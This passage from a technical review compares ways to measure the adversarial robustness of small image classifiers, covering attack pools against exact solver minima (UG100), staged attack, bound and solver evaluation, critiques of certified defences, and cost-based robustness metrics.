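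The solver used the attacks' results to save time. For example, if the best attack had found a change of size 0.100, the solver first searched only up to 0.105, and searched further if rounding kept it from finding a solution in that range. These first runs were limited to 120 seconds. If a run found a solution but couldn't prove it minimal, a second run had up to two hours. On average, the solver proved the minimum for 88% of images on the MNIST networks and 84% on the CIFAR-10 networks. The share ranged from 56% to 100% across networks, and network size predicted it poorly. The solver proved the minimum for 99.6% of images on one network with 79,510 parameters, but only 74.6% on another with 2,674.

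The table shows how far the attacks' distances exceeded the exact minimum on average, counting only the images that the solver finished:

| Attack | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIM (PGD without a random start) | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| PGD | 11.0 | 19.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5 | 10.7 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5 | 509 |
| DeepFool | 21.6 | 6.1 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4 | 31.8 |
| Random noise | 414 | 1,207 |
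| Best of all seven on each image | 4.1 | 2.2 |

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but only the fifth best on MNIST. An attack with a poor average can still be valuable, because the pool keeps the best result on each image. With faster settings, the Brendel-Bethge attack alone overestimated the CIFAR-10 minima by 51%, yet removing it raised the pool's error from 2.0% to 4.1%.

Those faster settings cut most attacks from a thousand or more steps to 100 or 200, and the pool did about as well, with errors of 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. All seven attacks together took about eight hours on a desktop computer, or roughly 0.7 seconds per image and network. The slower attacks and the solver used some 45,000 core-hours on a cluster, including test runs, or a little over one core-hour per image and network.

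A consistent overestimate can be corrected. If an attack's result were always 10% too high, dividing it by 1.1 would give the exact minimum. Marro and Lombardi therefore fitted a straight line that predicts the exact minimum from the pool's distance, and on average it accounted for about 99% of the variation between images. A line fitted to the distances from random noise still accounted for 91% on CIFAR-10, though those distances were 13 times too large. For the Brendel-Bethge attack, the figure was only 17%.

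They also fitted a more cautious line, meant to lie above the true minimum on only 1% of images. On images left out of the fit, the actual rate was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and 4.1% in the other. After solving many inputs exactly on a network, an evaluator could use such a line to get a statistical lower estimate for other inputs on that network from attacks alone. The pool's average error was 0.3% on one network and 8.8% on another, so a correction fitted to the first would be too small for the second.

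A 4% error in distance can cause a smaller or larger error in robust accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a 4% overshoot makes inputs look robust if their true minimum distance is between about 7.7/255 and 8/255. If the minimum distances were spread evenly from 0 to 16/255, that would be about 2% of inputs. If many were just below 8/255, the share could be much larger.

### How far small networks speak for large ones

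Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for reasonably accurate architectures that the solver could handle, but the CIFAR-10 networks still classify only 32% to 56% of images correctly. The averages also leave out every image that the solver didn't finish (44% of the images on one network), and nobody knows how well the attacks did on those.

Adversarial training made the attacks less accurate on all six architectures, raising the pool's overestimate by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. This matters because most leading robust models rely on it. None of the training methods was designed to disturb gradients, so we can't tell from UG100 how the pool would do against a defence that hides them. Marro and Lombardi say their results may not hold for other data or defences.

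UG100 therefore gives stronger evidence against relying on a single attack than for relying on a pool. If single attacks overshoot by 10% or 20% on a network with a few thousand parameters, there is little reason to trust one on a network with millions. The pool's small error shows only that several attacks together can be accurate when the problem is easy. It still lends some support to comparisons like that of Scionis and colleagues, who measure attacks against the best result of a pool because they have no exact minima for their models.

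Attacks could be tested on larger networks by using networks trained for verification. For the ordinary CNN-7 at 8/255 in the verification results, robust accuracy on the test set is between 35.49% and 36.83%. An attack that left 39% would have missed adversarial examples for at least 2% of the images. But training that tightens a verifier's bounds may well also make a network easier to attack accurately, so a good result on these networks would be limited evidence of how well the attack works on others.

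Marro and Lombardi know of only one earlier comparison of this kind. In 2017, Carlini and others checked a single attack on 90 MNIST images, using a network with about 20,000 parameters. The overshoot of a few per cent found on images doesn't carry over to detectors where changes to the input are discrete and priced. There, the greedy search for profitable evasions overshot the minimum by 80% on average.

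An attack's errors can change which models are selected. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) selects among neural networks trained for the same control task, such as regulating internet traffic. It uses a verifier to measure how strongly pairs of networks can disagree on the same input, then discards the networks that disagree most with the others. When gradient attacks replaced the verifier, they missed some of the largest disagreements, and the method kept unsuccessful networks that it had discarded with the verifier. These networks were controllers, but someone choosing between two classifiers could make the same mistake.

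Agreement between two inexact methods is weaker evidence that either is accurate. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses random sampling to find the perturbation size below which only a negligible share of the allowed changes cause an error. This size correlated strongly with attack estimates of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The correlation is useful for ranking inputs, but it would also appear if both methods overestimated that minimum by a similar factor.

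### Attack first, then bounds, then a solver

Attacks settle vulnerable inputs and fast bounds settle robust ones, so an evaluator can run both and keep the solver for what remains. Here is an invented test of 1,000 inputs at one perturbation size:

| Stage | Inputs | Seconds each | Result | Total seconds so far | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 1 | 380 broken | 1,000 | 0–62% |
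| Fast bounds | 620 | 1 | 450 certified | 1,620 | 45–62% |
| Solver, settled | 100 | 60 | 70 robust, 30 vulnerable | 7,620 | 52–59% |
| Solver, timed out | 70 | 300 | none | 28,620 | 52–59% |

The first two stages take 27 minutes and leave 170 inputs undecided. The solver then takes seven and a half hours to narrow the range from 17 points to 7. The 70 inputs that reach the 300-second limit account for 73% of the total running time but do not narrow the range.

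With a limit of 100 seconds, the evaluator would have got the same range in 14,620 seconds, about half the time. Nobody knows the right limit beforehand, so a sensible approach is to start with a short one, see how many inputs finish, and raise it only if the extra answers seem worth the time. UG100's limits of 120 and 7,200 seconds work this way.

The order of the first two stages matters less. Suppose the attack takes a seconds per input and breaks a share p of them, while the bounds take b seconds and certify a share q. Starting with the attack costs a + (1 − p)b per input, and starting with the bounds costs b + (1 − q)a. The attack should therefore go first if

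$$\frac{p}{a} > \frac{q}{b}.$$

In the example, p is 0.38, q is 0.45 and both methods take one second, so starting with the bounds would save 70 seconds, which is trivial compared with the solver's time.

Neither order checks the two methods against each other, because the second method runs only on the inputs that the first left undecided. Also running the bounds on the 380 broken inputs would add 380 seconds, about 1% of the total. If the bounds certified any of those inputs, one of the two programs would have to be faulty.

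The 70 inputs on which the solver timed out are the ones it found hardest, so the share that are robust may differ from the 70% found among the 100 inputs it settled. Assuming the same share would make 49 of the 70 robust and give a robust accuracy of about 57%, but that estimate could therefore be wrong. The range of 52% to 59% also describes only these 1,000 inputs. Allowing for sampling error widens it by about 3 points at each end.

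### The methods side by side

In this table, an error that is "too high" makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

| Method | Cost unit | Direction of error | Guarantee | Models covered | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks | Passes | Too high | Every success is real | Models with usable gradients | Masked gradients, poor settings |
| Query attacks | Queries | Too high | Every success is real | Any model that answers | Query budget runs out |
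| Exact or weighted graph search | Candidates examined, time | None, or too high by a known factor | Minimum cost, or within that factor | Any model with a valid estimate of remaining cost | Too many candidates, unrealistic graph |
| Greedy search | Candidates examined | Too high | Every success is real if the graph is realistic | Any model that returns scores | Misses a cheaper route |
| Interval and linear bounds | Computing time, memory | Too low | Proof for each certified input | Networks with supported layers; similar bounds exist for trees | Bounds too loose |
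| Exact solvers | Solver time | None if they finish | Exact answer | Small or easily verified networks, many tree ensembles | Timeouts, rounding, bugs |
| Randomized smoothing | Noisy passes | Too low | Proof with a stated probability | Any classifier, once replaced by a vote | Applies only to the vote |
| CLEVER | Gradients at random points | Either | None | Models with usable gradients | Misses steep regions |

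The right unit for measuring a method's resource use depends on which resource is scarce. *Position*, the 2025 paper on certified defences, notes that smoothing can spread its passes over any number of graphics cards and needs only enough memory for the model. Bound propagation may take only one pass through the network, but it needs a lot of time and memory. A third family, global Lipschitz methods, builds a network whose scores provably can't change faster than a fixed rate. Certifying can then be ten times faster than with smoothing, though these methods work with fewer architectures and often certify smaller regions. *Position* criticises the lack of comparisons of the resources these families need, which researchers rarely make, and the omission of smoothing and Lipschitz methods from the annual verification competition.

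Attacks and certificates can also test different functions, even when both start from the same model file. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports tests on five sabotaged versions of an MNIST network. One version was 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic and 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic, and another had the reverse. The other three misbehaved depending on the order in which the computer added numbers. The leading verifiers didn't cover all the ways these networks could run. Few ordinary networks will behave this badly by accident, but running the attack on the hardware and software used in deployment takes little effort and tests the function that attackers will face.

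### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

*Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Its first argument is that a security team can't use a certificate to determine whether someone has tampered with an input, because adversarial examples can receive certificates too. It concludes that the only reliable signal in practice is a missing certificate.

Its second argument concerns attackers who don't limit themselves to the certified norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, for example, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees the prediction only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 4.6/255, well below the usual limit. Slightly rotating or shifting the image can change it a lot in any norm, so an ordinary certificate is unlikely to cover these attacks.

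Certificates may even help attackers, who can use a published radius to rule out places to search. The paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access. More broadly, it warns that the word "guarantee" encourages owners to neglect other protections, which it calls security theatre.

The paper also acknowledges the objection that a certificate makes a model more secure even if the protection is incomplete. It predicts that false confidence will outweigh this benefit, but gives no evidence that owners behave that way.

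The reply seems right for evaluation. The first argument is much weaker there because an evaluator knows the true labels. The second is a reason to state the threat model next to the result. If a verifier certifies 66% of test images at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255, no attack within that limit can succeed on those images, which no number of failed attacks could establish. The paper says that the prediction will hold against attackers who stay within the certified norm and size.

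Disclosing a certified radius gives an attacker only limited help. It can save the attacker some queries, but it can't create an adversarial example inside that radius. A white-box attacker could compute the certificate anyway. Keeping it secret might slow down a black-box attacker, but an evaluation that depended on that secrecy would be weak for the same reason as a secret defence.

Still, the paper is right about deployed detectors, because a certificate that covers small changes to pixels or numerical features gives little assurance against a fraudster who opens a new account. The paper is less consistent about the attacker's effort. It treats the size of the certified region as a proxy for effort in one place and denies that it is one in another.

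### Pricing attacks and evaluations

One proposal is to measure the attacker's cost in time and money. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, use the same formula for training a model and for attacking it:

$$C = C_h \cdot t \cdot N,$$

where C_h is the price of the hardware per unit of time, t is the time per input and N is the number of inputs. An evaluator can use it too. At $1 an hour, the attack and the fast bounds in the invented test cost 45 cents and narrow the range of robust accuracy from 100 points to 17. The solver costs $7.50 and removes another 10 points.

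To predict how long an attack will take, the researchers borrow survival analysis from medicine, where it estimates how long patients live after a diagnosis. Let S(t) be the probability that the model hasn't yet made an error after t seconds of attack, and t* the longest time observed. The expected survival time is

$$E[T] = \int_0^{t^*} S(t)\, dt.$$

They fit S to the results of many training runs, using settings such as network depth and the number of training rounds. The fitted model predicts how a new setting would affect survival time. They aim to reject poor settings during routine tuning without formal verification, which is reasonable because a quick successful attack is enough to reject a model.

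However, survival time alone is a poor measure of robustness. Suppose two classifiers both fail after 100 passes and at the same perturbation size. If a pass takes 1 millisecond on the first and 10 milliseconds on the second, their survival times are 0.1 and 1 second, even though the second is no more robust. In the study, deeper networks survived slightly longer, which the researchers attribute mainly to the time each prediction takes.

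The result can also depend on when the evaluator stops. If half the inputs fail immediately and the other half never fail, the expected survival time is half the time limit t*, or 30 seconds with a one-minute limit and five minutes with a ten-minute limit. A defence that hides its gradients would do well on this measure for the same reason it does well against PGD.

Meyers and colleagues call a model clearly broken if improving it takes more effort than finding a counterexample. They treat both efforts as proportional to the time per input, and the verdict depends on that choice. Training for ten hours on 50,000 images takes 0.72 seconds per image, so the model passes if an attack needs one second per input. But an attacker may need only one success. The comparison is then between one second and ten hours, and almost any model would fail.

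The formula assumes that attacker and defender use similar hardware and that cost grows in proportion to time. The first assumption is fairly harmless, since anyone can rent a graphics card and a different price only multiplies the result. The second leaves out expert time. Besides the four months spent on the UG100 networks, Marro and Lombardi needed about three months to tune the attacks, and at any normal salary that work would cost far more than eight hours on a desktop computer.

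Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues applied the method to several types of graphics card in a second paper, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024). Newer, more powerful cards trained models faster, but their extra cost and electricity use far outweighed the small gains in accuracy. Models trained on cards sold only for running finished models were more robust than those trained on cards designed for training, even after the researchers accounted for the slower clock speed.

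The first result is useful to anyone with a limited budget. The second needs more support, because the procedure tunes the settings separately for each card, and cards with different amounts of memory favour different settings. The advantage could therefore come from the settings rather than the hardware. In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) presents the second result as evidence that low-cost, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without a loss of accuracy, and lists the paper as submitted but not yet published.

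The same paper expresses hope that models can be verified with few samples where safety standards allow failure rates of one in a trillion or less. Attack times can't establish such a rate, because a survival model fitted to attacked inputs describes how fast an attacker succeeds rather than how often the classifier fails in ordinary trials. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a trillion with 95% confidence would take about 3 trillion ordinary trials without a failure.

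Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues propose evaluating attacks on large language models by the total number of arithmetic operations, which doesn't depend on the speed of the hardware. They count operations because attacks with the same number of queries can differ in computation by orders of magnitude. For classifiers, counting operations would remove the effect of a slow graphics card, but a deeper network would still look harder to attack because each pass through it takes more operations.
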